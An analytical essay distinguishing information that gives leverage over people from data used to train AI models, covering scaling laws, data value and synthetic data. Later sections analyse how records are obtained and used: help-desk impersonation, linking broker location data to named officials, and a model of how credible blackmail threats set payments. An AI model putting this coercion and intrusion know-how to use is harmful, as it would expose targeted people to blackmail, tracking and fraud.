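# Data that gives leverage over people and data that makes AI more capable

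## Two ways the same records can give power

Information can give power in at least two ways. Specific facts about a person or organisation can let whoever knows them coerce, predict, impersonate or outbargain that person or organisation. Large collections of examples can let an AI developer build a model that does more things well. Negotiators, spies and blackmailers have long dealt in specific facts, while the trade in examples is recent and developed alongside machine learning. People who write about AI and power tend to call both "data", which can cause confusion because the same records can serve either purpose.

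Imagine a company that makes industrial pumps, with 400 employees and ten years of email on its servers. A competitor obtains the archive while negotiating to buy one of the company's factories. The asking price is $55 million. In one thread, the finance director tells the board that the company would take $40 million if pressed. In another, the head of sales begs a colleague to keep quiet about a stake in one of the firm's suppliers. The competitor now knows how low it can bid, and it can threaten to expose the head of sales. It needs only those two threads for this purpose, out of a few million messages.

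Now suppose an AI developer buys the same archive (such sales do happen) and trains a model on it. The developer wants the thousands of routine threads and doesn't care about the factory or the head of sales. In these threads, somebody asks for a quote, and somebody else notices that the delivery date can't be right, checks with the warehouse, apologises to the customer and sends a corrected version. Training on enough of them makes a model better at office work, including at companies that appear nowhere in the archive. Deleting the two threads that the competitor valued would barely change the model.

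*Leverage data* is information about an identified person or organisation that lets its holder coerce, predict, impersonate or outbargain them. *Training data* is a set of examples that a developer uses to adjust a model's weights so that the model performs better in general. The difference lies in how the data is used, so the same email can be both, even for the same holder.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a model as layers of simple connected processing units, where each weight is the strength of one connection. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. If the model is trained on the pump maker's archive, the mistake might be a wrong guess at the next word of an email. Any one email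 changes the weights very slightly, and the changes that last mostly reflect what many emails have in common.

A model can also use text without any change to its weights, when a user or a program supplies the text as context while the model works. The competitor could put the archive in a model's context and ask for the lowest price the board would accept. The model would read every message without being trained on any of them, so the archive would serve purely as leverage data. "The AI company has our emails" can therefore mean that the company has data to train a model on, or that it has leverage over the people who wrote them.

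Leverage data is different from "data leverage", which Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) define in *Data Leverage* as the power that comes from computing technologies' dependence on data that people generate. In their sense, the public has leverage over technology companies because people can withhold their data (a "data strike"), redirect it to a competitor, or corrupt it. *Back to the basics of data leverage*, which restates the idea for the AI industry of 2026, acknowledges that huge training sets have weakened any one contributor's bargaining position. It argues that the prospects are better in niches where only a handful of experts can supply the examples or judge the results. This bargaining power exists because AI developers need training data. Leverage data consists of facts about a target, and the competitor with the $40 million figure has leverage without withholding any data.

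### Taking the names out

A rough test for telling the two uses apart is whether the data keeps its value without names and other identifying details. Most training data does, while most leverage data does not. A bidder gains nothing from learning that some company would take $40 million for some factory. But a model can learn nearly as much about correcting quotes from a thread in which Person A corrects a quote for Customer B as from the original thread.

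The evidence on the training side is encouraging but thin, and much of it comes from medicine, where hospitals have strong reasons to strip names. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Vakili and colleagues replaced identifying details before training a Swedish clinical model and got near-identical results on later tasks. It also cites a study of five clinical tasks in which the losses varied. In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) trained models on medical and legal texts but never trained them to predict a name, or any word that occurred in only one patient's records. The models stayed useful, but they were small and of an older design. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (Landes, Chaise and colleagues,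 2025) notes that researchers have made little effort to understand the effects of training on redacted text.

Leading developers at least act as though names were dispensable. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* says the company has built a filter that masks personal information before training "while preserving valuable context". OpenAI has legal and reputational reasons to do this, so it might mask the data even if that made its models less capable. Still, masking would be an odd choice if names contributed much to capability. Some names do matter, and a model that didn't know the names of heads of state would be worse. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that models may learn from personal information how names and addresses work in language and who well-known public figures are.

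The sharpest numbers concern context, not training. Deußer and colleagues gave five models (older ones, such as GPT-4o mini) the questions from eleven standard tests, once as written and once with consistent placeholders, so that every "London" in a text became the same numbered location tag. They turned the placeholders in the answers back into names before marking. On a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 both times. On a test in which the model must find answers in documents supplied with the question, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. Both tests are thick with names, at roughly 67 and 79 mentions per question, so the number of names doesn't explain the gap. A likelier explanation is that the document test asks about particular people, places and events, whereas in the reasoning test the names are only labels. (The tool was overzealous, and in one question it masked the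 Earth and the Sun, so the results overstate what hiding personal details alone would cost.)

When the researchers replaced every name with the same blank marker, the reasoning score dropped to 0.52. The model needed to be able to tell the characters apart, but it didn't need their names. The same is presumably true of the pump maker's emails. A model would need to be able to tell that the person who promised the delivery date is the person who later apologises for it, but not that her name is Maria.

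The test is rough, partly because deleting names often fails to hide people's identities. Boutet and colleagues point out that a word that appears in only one patient's file can identify that patient as surely as a surname. A competitor who knows the pump industry could work out in about a minute which factory the finance director meant. The test works only if the identities are really gone, because an archive without names can still give a lot of leverage to a reader who can put the names back.

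Guaranteeing that personal details are gone from a model also makes it less capable. The strictest method, differential privacy, mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Developers usually achieve this by capping how much each record can change the model's weights and adding random noise. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was at the time the largest open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone can download) trained this way from the start. Its developers detected no memorisation, meaning that they could not extract particular training records from it, but they report that it was less capable than models without the guarantee. Capping and noise limit what a model learns from any rare record, whether it contains a patient's secret or a useful fact, so the model loses some of both.

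### Why "rival" is the wrong word

Economists call a good rival when one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2019). Data is nonrival because many people can use it at once without using it up. A thousand developers could train models on the pump maker's archive and every email would still be there. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Data in bulk is often also excludable, since a firm can encrypt it and monitor who accesses it. In slides for a 2020 talk, Jones and Tonetti note that the data they have in mind "can be useful even if anonymous", and that they deliberately leave out uses such as charging different customers different prices.

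Leverage data is non-rival, like training data, even though a secret seems to lose its value as it spreads. Anyone can copy a secret freely. If the competitor forwards the $40 million figure to a second bidder, the competitor still knows it.

The price of the factory changes once a second bidder also knows the company's limit. Suppose the asking price is $55 million, the competitor would pay up to $60 million, and the second bidder would pay up to $50 million. While only the competitor knows the limit, the second bidder is put off by the asking price and stays away, so the competitor can buy for about $40 million and save $15 million on the asking price. Once the second bidder knows the limit too, it joins the bidding, and the competitor has to pay about $50 million to win, which reduces the saving to $5 million. The other $10 million was *exclusivity value*, the part of a fact's value that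 exists only while few others know it.

American trade secret law rests on the same idea. Under the U.S. Code (2021), information counts as a trade secret only if it derives economic value "from not being generally known". The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined* adds that facts an employee has memorised on the job can be trade secrets, but the "personal skills, talents, or abilities" the employee develops there cannot. A clerk who leaves the pump maker after ten years of handling its correspondence may have no right to use its price floor elsewhere, but is free to use the skill of calming angry customers. Ideally, a model trained on the archive would likewise learn the skills without retaining the confidential facts.

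The legal distinction differs from the one between leverage data and training data, however. A secret formula can be a trade secret even if it isn't about any particular person. A compilation of public facts can also be a trade secret if the combination is novel, and some training sets could fit that description. Training data can also be more valuable when it is exclusive, since a developer gains no lead from examples that all its competitors have.

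### Hayek's two kinds of knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar distinction when arguing against central economic planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) contrasts scientific knowledge, the "knowledge of general rules", with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A group of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but particular knowledge is scattered among individuals, such as the shipper who knows which tramp steamers are sailing half empty or the estate agent who knows of a passing opportunity. Hayek's examples of particular knowledge include "knowledge of people".

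Leverage data closely fits Hayek's description of particular knowledge. His shipper profits from a fact that is specific, fleeting and unknown to others, and so does the bidder who knows about the $40 million. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, a commentary on the essay, takes Hayek's category to include a person's own preferences, opportunity costs and trade-offs, which determine their negotiating limit. Hayek also makes a point related to the anonymity test. He argues that particular knowledge cannot enter into statistics because statisticians lump together items that differ in location, quality and other details, and a specific decision may depend on those details.

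Hayek insists that society gains when the shipper fills an empty hold. Leverage data, by contrast, is knowledge about somebody else, to be used on them, and the head of sales gains nothing when the competitor is well informed.

Hayek's distinction fits the training side less closely. Training data consists of particulars, such as an email about one Tuesday's delivery, and anything resembling a general rule appears only after training, in the weights. What Hayek calls scientific knowledge therefore corresponds to the trained model, not the training examples.

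Hayek also held that nobody could gather particular knowledge in one place, a claim that already fits an email archive poorly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens the claim generally by moving local facts and rules of thumb into databases and model weights that a central office can copy at almost no cost. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but they suggest that Walmart can now reverse that advantage with machine learning and detailed sales records. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move the other way, since headquarters has a good deal of hard-to-articulate know-how that AI could give to the owner of a single restaurant.

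The two sides are partly talking about different things. A database stores the fact about this customer and her ice cream, which whoever wants to sell to her can use, while a model's weights mostly store what customers in general tend to do. Goldfarb's restaurant owner gets help with forecasting demand and managing stock, and the same weights can provide those skills to any number of restaurants at once. Walmart's advantage over the shopkeeper depends on having the records themselves.

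## What training data adds to a model

Developers train a model in stages, and how much one more document adds depends heavily on which stage they use it in. A document that makes no measurable difference among trillions of words can matter a good deal in a small set that experts chose for a purpose.

### From text to skill

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about 0.8 English words on average). In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose an email in the pump maker's archive reads "The delivery date can't be right, so I checked with the", and the next token is "warehouse". The *loss* on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is 1.6 if the model gave "warehouse" a 20% chance,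 0.7 if it gave 50%, and zero if it gave 100%.

The training algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, one batch of passages at a time. Without any explicit teaching, the updates gradually favour weights that keep track of who promised what and which dates are possible, because a model that does this predicts emails better. Training typically uses 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens of text, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

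A model that has only been pre-trained continues text rather than carrying out requests. If a user asks it for a corrected price quote, it may well write another customer's request for a quote. Developers therefore train it further on demonstrations, which are worked examples of a task done well. The training calculations can be the same as in pre-training, but the developer chooses the text much more carefully.

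A graded task consists of a problem and a way of checking the answer, and needs no worked example. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely in future. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, gave the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code eight attempts at each of 1,700 expert-written programming tasks. An attempt's score was the share of hidden checks it passed, but on most tasks it scored zero if it broke something that had worked before. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks could still be the best of the eight, and training would then shift the weights towards it.

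Some developers build simulated workplaces for this purpose. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional online shop for PC parts with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and support tickets. The model works as a customer support agent with 23 software tools, and a second model marks its answers against an expert's checklist. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that suppliers also copy the interfaces of websites such as DoorDash, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies to train its ChatGPT agent. Barber and Denain, in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, call such environments central to how the leading labs now train their models.

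### The 2022 scaling law

The best-known attempt to put a number on the value of text concerns pre-training only. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens each and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average loss per token at the end of pre-training, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. A and B set how large these extra losses are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model or the dataset grows. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7,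 α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The formula helps developers decide how to divide computing power between a larger model and more text. Earlier work had advised developers with ten times more computing power to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which used the same amount of computing power but had 280 billion weights and trained on only 300 billion tokens. Based on this result, developers adopted a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight.

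Many developers have since moved far past that ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, and that a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. *Common Corpus* (2025) gives the extreme example of the smallest Qwen 3 model, which has 0.6 billion weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 3,000 times the 2022 optimum.

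The constants were also inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The formula with its printed constants fitted these points badly. One reason was that the original team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when the number raised to that power is in the billions. The team's fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the team's leads later confirmed. The re-fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These values agree with the rule of 20 tokens per weight, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

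### What one more person's text is worth

Take a model that trains on 15 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the penalty for limited text, B/D^β, is about 0.084. If the developer adds a small amount of text ΔD, the loss falls by approximately

β × (B/D^β) × (ΔD/D)

The model's size does not affect this calculation, because N appears only in the other penalty. Suppose one person contributes 10 million tokens, which is about 8 million words, or 1,000 words a day for 22 years. Suppose also that the pump maker's archive contains 500 million tokens, which is plausible for a few million messages.

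| Added text | Fall in loss, 2022 constants | Fall in loss, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more (150 billion tokens) | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Pump maker's archive (500 million tokens) | 0.0000008 | 0.0000004 |
| One person (10 million tokens) | 0.00000002 | 0.000000008 |

When the loss falls by 0.0002, the probability the model gives to the right token rises by about 0.02% on average, for example from 20% to 20.004%. The person's 22 years of writing raise that probability by less than one part in 50 million.

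These figures are imprecise. The re-fit's estimate of B has a standard error of more than half its value, and 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the largest dataset in the original experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further researchers extrapolate to larger training runs. But even if the estimated effect of one person's contribution were a hundred times too small, that contribution would lower the loss by only about two millionths.

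In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) directly measured the effect of adding a single passage to the training data. They trained 32 small models from scratch, some of them identical except for an extra 194-token passage in one row of one batch. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a readable passage predicted it better than the otherwise identical models did, with a loss about 0.04 lower. The advantage then decayed, and the loss on other text showed no clear change. The models were tiny by current standards (124 million weights), but the dataset was small too, which should have made a single passage matter more.

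### Why the average understates some data

The formula treats every token as average, but training examples vary widely in how much they affect a model. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scored examples by how far they moved a model towards its final weights. The highest-scoring examples moved it noticeably, while the lowest-scoring ones had almost no effect or moved it away from those weights.

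The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so large gains on rare subjects barely change it. Suppose that one token in a million concerns ordering industrial pumps, and that the archive cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 2. That would be a big improvement for anyone who orders pumps, but the overall loss would fall by only 0.000001, close to the figure in the table. An archive can have this large an effect on a narrow subject if few other documents cover it.

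The same holds for single facts. In the *Rewriting History* (2025) experiments, adding documents that mentioned a particular fact to the pre-training text consistently made the model more likely to learn it, and removing them consistently made it less likely. Models still sometimes missed a fact despite the extra documents or learned it despite the removal. But if only three documents in the world mention a fact, each one matters far more to whether a model learns it than its token count suggests.

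The largest departures from the average come after pre-training. The 1,700 programming tasks raised Kimi K2.7 Code's score on all six outside tests that Mehta and colleagues tried. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing software, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line jobs. On SWE-Marathon, where each job can run for hours, the model solved 5 of the 20 tasks instead of 1, although no training task was nearly that long.

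The three researchers work for Surge AI, which sells this sort of data, and their experiment compares the model before and after training, not expert tasks with cheaper ones. It therefore shows that a small set can help a great deal, but not how much of the gain came from using experts. In their analysis of the failures, the median failed attempt on DeepSWE before the training already passed 86% of the checks for the requested feature. The model could mostly program already, but it would miss a requirement or test only the cases its own code handled. The 1,700 tasks taught it to avoid these mistakes. That probably explains why so little data helped so much, and it also means that the same tasks would have been nearly useless to a model without the pre-training.

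The simulated PC shop gave a similar result. After one pass through 1,000 tasks, the model GLM 4.6 solved 36.76% of unseen tasks in the shop, up from 25.37%, and improved by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points on three outside tests of tool use and customer service. According to *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. Surge AI built this environment too, but there is similar evidence from elsewhere. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained on 1,000 to 3,000 graded research tasks beat rivals that had used roughly ten times as much data.

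*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on just 78 demonstrations of software and research work, each recording a whole job from the request to the result. The model scored 73.5% on a test of such work, against 45.1% for the best of the established models in the comparison, and it also beat models trained on 10,000 examples. The 78 records average 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total. The prolific writer in the table contributed about three times as many tokens, with no visible effect.

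Assembling the 78 requests took a lot of work. The team got 60 from working developers and researchers and picked the other 18 from several thousand that a model had drafted from real code changes, with four doctoral students checking the quality. Selection also matters a lot in mathematics. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full pool of 8,523.

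A few hundred good examples are not always enough. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) trained models on worked reasoning across many subjects, and their performance was still rising at 500,000 examples. A small set seems to be enough when it draws out something the model can nearly do already, but more examples still help when the model has to learn knowledge along with the reasoning.

### Substitutes for new text

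A developer who can't get more text can train on the same text again. The gains typically fade after about four passes, and with enough repetition the model gets worse at predicting text it hasn't seen.

Rewriting training text works better than repeating it. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used a small model to rephrase web pages or turn them into other forms, such as turning a sentence about the history of the Delphi method into a question and answer. They rewarded the small model for staying faithful to the source and for covering what the main model had yet to learn. Measured in tokens of fresh text, rewriting helped 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as plain repetition. At two of the three model sizes, it also beat training on the equivalent amount of new human text.

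*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that rewritten web pages simply pass on the knowledge of a bigger model. In controlled experiments that generated more than a trillion tokens, a rewriter with 1 billion weights did as well as one with 27 billion. The form of the output mattered much more. Web pages rewritten as mathematical word problems gave an average test score of 15.3, against 13.8 for the best ordinary web text, while several other styles of rewriting did worse than ordinary text. Apparently a model misses a good deal of what a page could teach it when it sees the page only as written.

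Computing power can also substitute for data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model they could train on only 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. During training, they pulled the weights towards zero much more strongly than usual, which discourages a model from memorising its examples, and they averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. In a separate test on mathematical text, their approach did better with 4 billion tokens than standard training did with 73 billion.

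All of these experiments are small next to a leading lab's training run, and Kim and colleagues' main dataset was 75,000 times smaller than the 15 trillion tokens in the example above. If developers train model after model on unrestricted synthetic text from earlier models, the models gradually stop learning rare cases, which is why Yu and Xiong tie each rewrite to a human source. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) argue in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that synthetic data can't fully replace varied real data for unusual cases and new fields.

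### How much public text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate of the usable stock of public human text. The estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and the possibility of training on the same text more than once. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers kept training small models on very large amounts of text. Yu and Xiong still relied on this work in May 2026, when they described the leading labs as moving from a shortage of computing power to a shortage of text.

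The estimate deserves some caution, since the same group predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date after other researchers showed that well-filtered web pages can be as useful as books and papers, and that training on the same text a few times does little harm. However, some text that anyone can read is no longer available for training, because website owners block AI crawlers. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) points to a sharp rise in the number of these sites since mid-2023. Kim and colleagues also cite growth of only about 3% a year in web text, compared with a fourfold annual increase in the computing power that developers use for pre-training.

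If the scaling law held up to 300 trillion tokens, running out of public text would matter less than it sounds. Going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.05 with the 2022 constants and 0.02 with the re-fit, a real gain but one that takes twenty times as much text. Adding more text of the same sort is an inefficient way to improve a model that has already seen so much, which helps explain why developers now put so much effort into rewriting, selection and graded tasks.

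### One person's records and one firm's

In bulk pre-training, then, the records of one person or one ordinary firm have a marginal value close to zero, although there would be no model without everyone's records. About 300 archives the size of the pump maker's would make up 1% of a 15-trillion-token dataset, and even together they would change the average loss only in the fourth decimal place.

The value can be much higher when records cover a subject on which little other text exists, such as the repair history of a rare machine, or contain facts that appear nowhere else. Whether a model should retain such facts is a separate question, as is the risk of memorisation. Many firms' records together could also supply text that the public web mostly lacks, since people publish finished reports but seldom the emails in which colleagues argued about them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas stress that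 a dataset's value depends on what the buyer already holds, so the first large collection of office correspondence should be worth far more to a developer than the tenth.

Records can also be turned into tasks for later training. A thread in which the pump maker's staff correct a quote contains a request, the relevant facts and a result that the customer accepted, which is most of what a graded task needs. Xiao and colleagues did something similar when they had a model turn real code changes into requests. For this purpose, a few hundred well-documented jobs could be worth more than the rest of the archive, though somebody has to find them, check them and write the tests. Simulation limits what the firm could charge for them, because a model can also learn better customer service from simulated customers, as one did in the simulated PC shop.

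## How information about a person or organisation becomes leverage

An email that adds nothing measurable to a model can be very useful to someone who wants power over the person who wrote it. To profit from the thread about the head of sales and the stake in a supplier, the pump maker's competitor has to obtain it, tie it to a named person, verify it, interpret it and turn it into an action such as a threat. Even then, the head of sales may respond in a way that ruins the plan.

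### From record to response

Information can be stolen or bought only if it has been recorded, but records are often easier to obtain than they should be. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), a report by a firm that helps victims of cyber extortion, describes a group called Silent Ransom whose members phone law firm staff, pose as IT support and talk them into giving up passwords or remote access. Some have walked into law offices pretending to be technicians and stolen files from the computers. Records are also for sale. A 2025 US Department of Justice rule, which restricts sales of Americans' personal data to countries the department considers a security risk, describes black-market services that pay insiders at Chinese technology and telecom companies so that anyone with money can look up a person's call records, hotel bookings or location.

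The holder then has to match the record to the right person. Two employees may share a name, and a phone's registered owner may not be the person who carries it. A wrong match can be worse for the holder than no match, because someone threatened with another person's record has nothing to hide and good reason to report the threat to the police.

Verification can fail because the holder may be wrong about the record or the target may doubt that the holder has it. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) discusses a 2025 campaign in which the criminal group CL0P stole data from companies that used Oracle's business software. Most victims couldn't work out what had been stolen. Coveware says that in 2021 this would have coincided with high rates of negotiation and payment, but the 2025 campaign was among CL0P's least successful.

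A genuine record can still mislead. The head of sales may have told the chief executive about the stake years ago, and the board may have rejected the finance director's $40 million figure the day after the email. A phone that visits a cancer clinic every week could belong to a patient, a nurse or a courier. The holder usually needs other records to interpret one correctly, so a whole mailbox is more useful than one stolen message.

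Acting on a fact is also risky. Blackmail is a crime, and the competitor can't threaten the head of sales without revealing that it has read the company's email. The head of sales may still refuse, go to the police or confess to the chief executive first. Confessing causes some of the harm at once, but it removes the blackmailer's leverage.

### Phones at American bases in Germany

The best public evidence on the early steps comes from location data. Many phone apps report a phone's location along with its advertising ID, a code that identifies the device rather than its owner, and data brokers resell these reports. The Department of Justice cites a 2024 investigation in which the magazine WIRED bought such data from a US broker and tracked phones around bases in Germany that American forces use.

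| Base | Devices | Location signals |
|---|---|---|
| Büchel, where the US reportedly stores up to 15 nuclear weapons | up to 189 | 38,474 |
| Grafenwöhr, where thousands of US troops are stationed | up to 1,257 | 191,415 |
| Ramstein, which supports some US drone operations | nearly 2,000 | 164,223 |

At Büchel, this averages about 200 signals per device. The investigators could use the signals to work out people's working hours, map the entrances and exits they used, find the spots they visited most, and track them to their homes.

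The rule describes how journalists bought 3.6 billion location points, covering millions of people, and built movement profiles for tens of thousands of military and national security officials. The broker never supplied names, but linking a device to a name took little extra work, because knowing that a phone is at one house at night and at one base during the day identifies its owner fairly well. From the profiles, the journalists could work out where the officials lived and worked, and then their names, education, family situations and hobbies.

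None of this shows that anyone has used such data to coerce a soldier. WIRED wrote that spies could use embarrassing information for blackmail, and the Department repeats the warning. But the location data doesn't show what a visit to a certain address meant, whether the soldier minded other people knowing, or whether the soldier would give in rather than report the approach to a security officer, all of which a blackmailer would need to know. The Department also consulted classified material, which may include real cases, but says that the public record is enough to justify the rule.

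The investigations are more convincing evidence that location data helps an enemy predict people's movements than that it gives the enemy leverage over them. The data can show when a gate is quiet even if it reveals nothing the guards are ashamed of.

### Four uses of leverage data

Someone who has information about a person or organisation can use it to coerce them, predict their actions, gain access by impersonating somebody, or use knowledge of their limits in bargaining.

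Blackmail is the form of coercion that depends most directly on information. Shavell's *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality* defines it as threatening to expose information unless the victim gives up money or something else of value. The paper defines extortion as threatening to injure a person or damage their property in the future, and robbery as threatening immediate physical harm. Leverage data can also help with extortion, since a home address makes a threat of violence more frightening.

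Records about one person may help make predictions about another. According to the Department of Justice, journalists found in October 2024 that they could follow the confidential movements of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris through a fitness app that their bodyguards used. The bodyguards left the app on when they went jogging off duty, and the president or candidate they protected was probably staying nearby.

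Intruders can use facts about an organisation to impersonate its staff and get into its systems. Coveware reports that in the second quarter of 2026, intruders relied heavily on help desks, password resets and account recovery, where a convincing caller can get in without breaking through any technical defences. Such a caller could learn from the pump maker's archive which contractor looks after the computers, who is on holiday this week and how the finance director signs off. The impersonation fails if the help desk hangs up and rings the employee back on a known number.

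In bargaining, a competitor who knows the pump maker's $40 million limit can make a low offer and wait, without threatening or lying. The competitor may still not get that price. If the pump maker learned that the competitor would pay up to $60 million, it could hold out for more, and two equally patient sides might settle near $50 million.

A blackmailer has to tell the target what it knows, whereas prediction, impersonation and bargaining work best when the target suspects nothing. Once warned, guards can change their routine, a firm can reset its passwords, and a seller can look for other bidders. The competitor may therefore have to choose between blackmailing the head of sales and using the pump maker's price floor to bargain for the factory. If it makes the threat, the pump maker may discover that its email has leaked, guess that the bidder knows its price floor and take the factory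 off the market. The competitor could then lose the $15 million it hoped to save, while the threat might bring in only a few tens of thousands of dollars.

### The most a target will concede

Suppose that exposure would do a target harm worth H. Let p be the probability of exposure if the target refuses a demand, and q the probability if it complies. Refusing costs the target pH on average. Complying costs qH plus whatever the target concedes. The target is better off complying only if the concession is smaller than

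(p − q)H

Suppose the head of sales would lose $100,000 if the stake came to light. The blackmailer may be bluffing, so the probability of exposure after a refusal, p, is 0.6. The probability of exposure after payment, q, is 0.3, because the blackmailer may break its word or somebody else may leak the story. Refusing costs $60,000 on average, and complying costs $30,000 plus the payment. The head of sales will therefore pay at most $30,000, less than a third of the harm.

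| Case | H | p | q | Most the target will concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | $30,000 |
| Completely reliable promise of silence | $100,000 | 0.6 | 0 | $60,000 |
| More believable threat | $100,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 | $60,000 |
| More believable threat, less believable promise | $100,000 | 0.9 | 0.6 | $30,000 |
| Paying buys no safety | $100,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | $0 |

A secret gives no leverage, no matter how damaging it is, if it is as likely to come out when the target pays as when they refuse. Even a target who is certain to be ruined has no reason to pay if paying won't prevent it. When other people also know the secret, it is usually more likely to come out after the target pays, because the blackmailer can't promise that they will stay quiet.

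Some of the harm also happens even if the target pays. Coveware points out that a company whose data has leaked must still by law notify regulators and others. If this notification accounts for $60,000 of the $100,000 in harm, only the other $40,000 depends on the blackmailer, and the most the target will pay drops to 0.3 × $40,000, or $12,000.

The formula assumes that targets weigh average losses calmly. Frightened people may pay more than it predicts, and Coveware finds that first-time victims are especially averse to losses. Targets may also misjudge p and q, and the blackmailer has good reason to encourage this.

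### Why threats fail

The early theory of blackmail was mostly about how to make the victim believe the threat. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first delivered in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) described a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg listed four remedies: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

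The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that coercive violence has to be "avoidable by accommodation" (quoted in Pauly 2025, *The Art of Coercion*). Pauly argues that scholars and governments have concentrated on the threat and neglected the promise to hold back if the target complies. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable make the promise less believable. The table shows this in the row where p and q both rise by 0.3 and the target concedes no more than before. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* also treats a reputation for restraint as part of what makes coercion work.

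*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a blackmailer who can't guarantee to punish a refusal or to spare a victim who pays. If exposing the victim would leave the blackmailer any worse off, the victim can safely ignore the threat. If the blackmailer would gain from exposure, say by selling the story, the outcome depends on whether the game has a fixed last round. If it does, the blackmailer will expose the victim in that round whether or not the victim pays, so the victim won't pay then. With no later payment to wait for, the blackmailer has no reason to keep quiet in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the victim never pays. If the game has no fixed end, the victim may pay in instalments indefinitely, because the blackmailer keeps quiet to go on receiving them.

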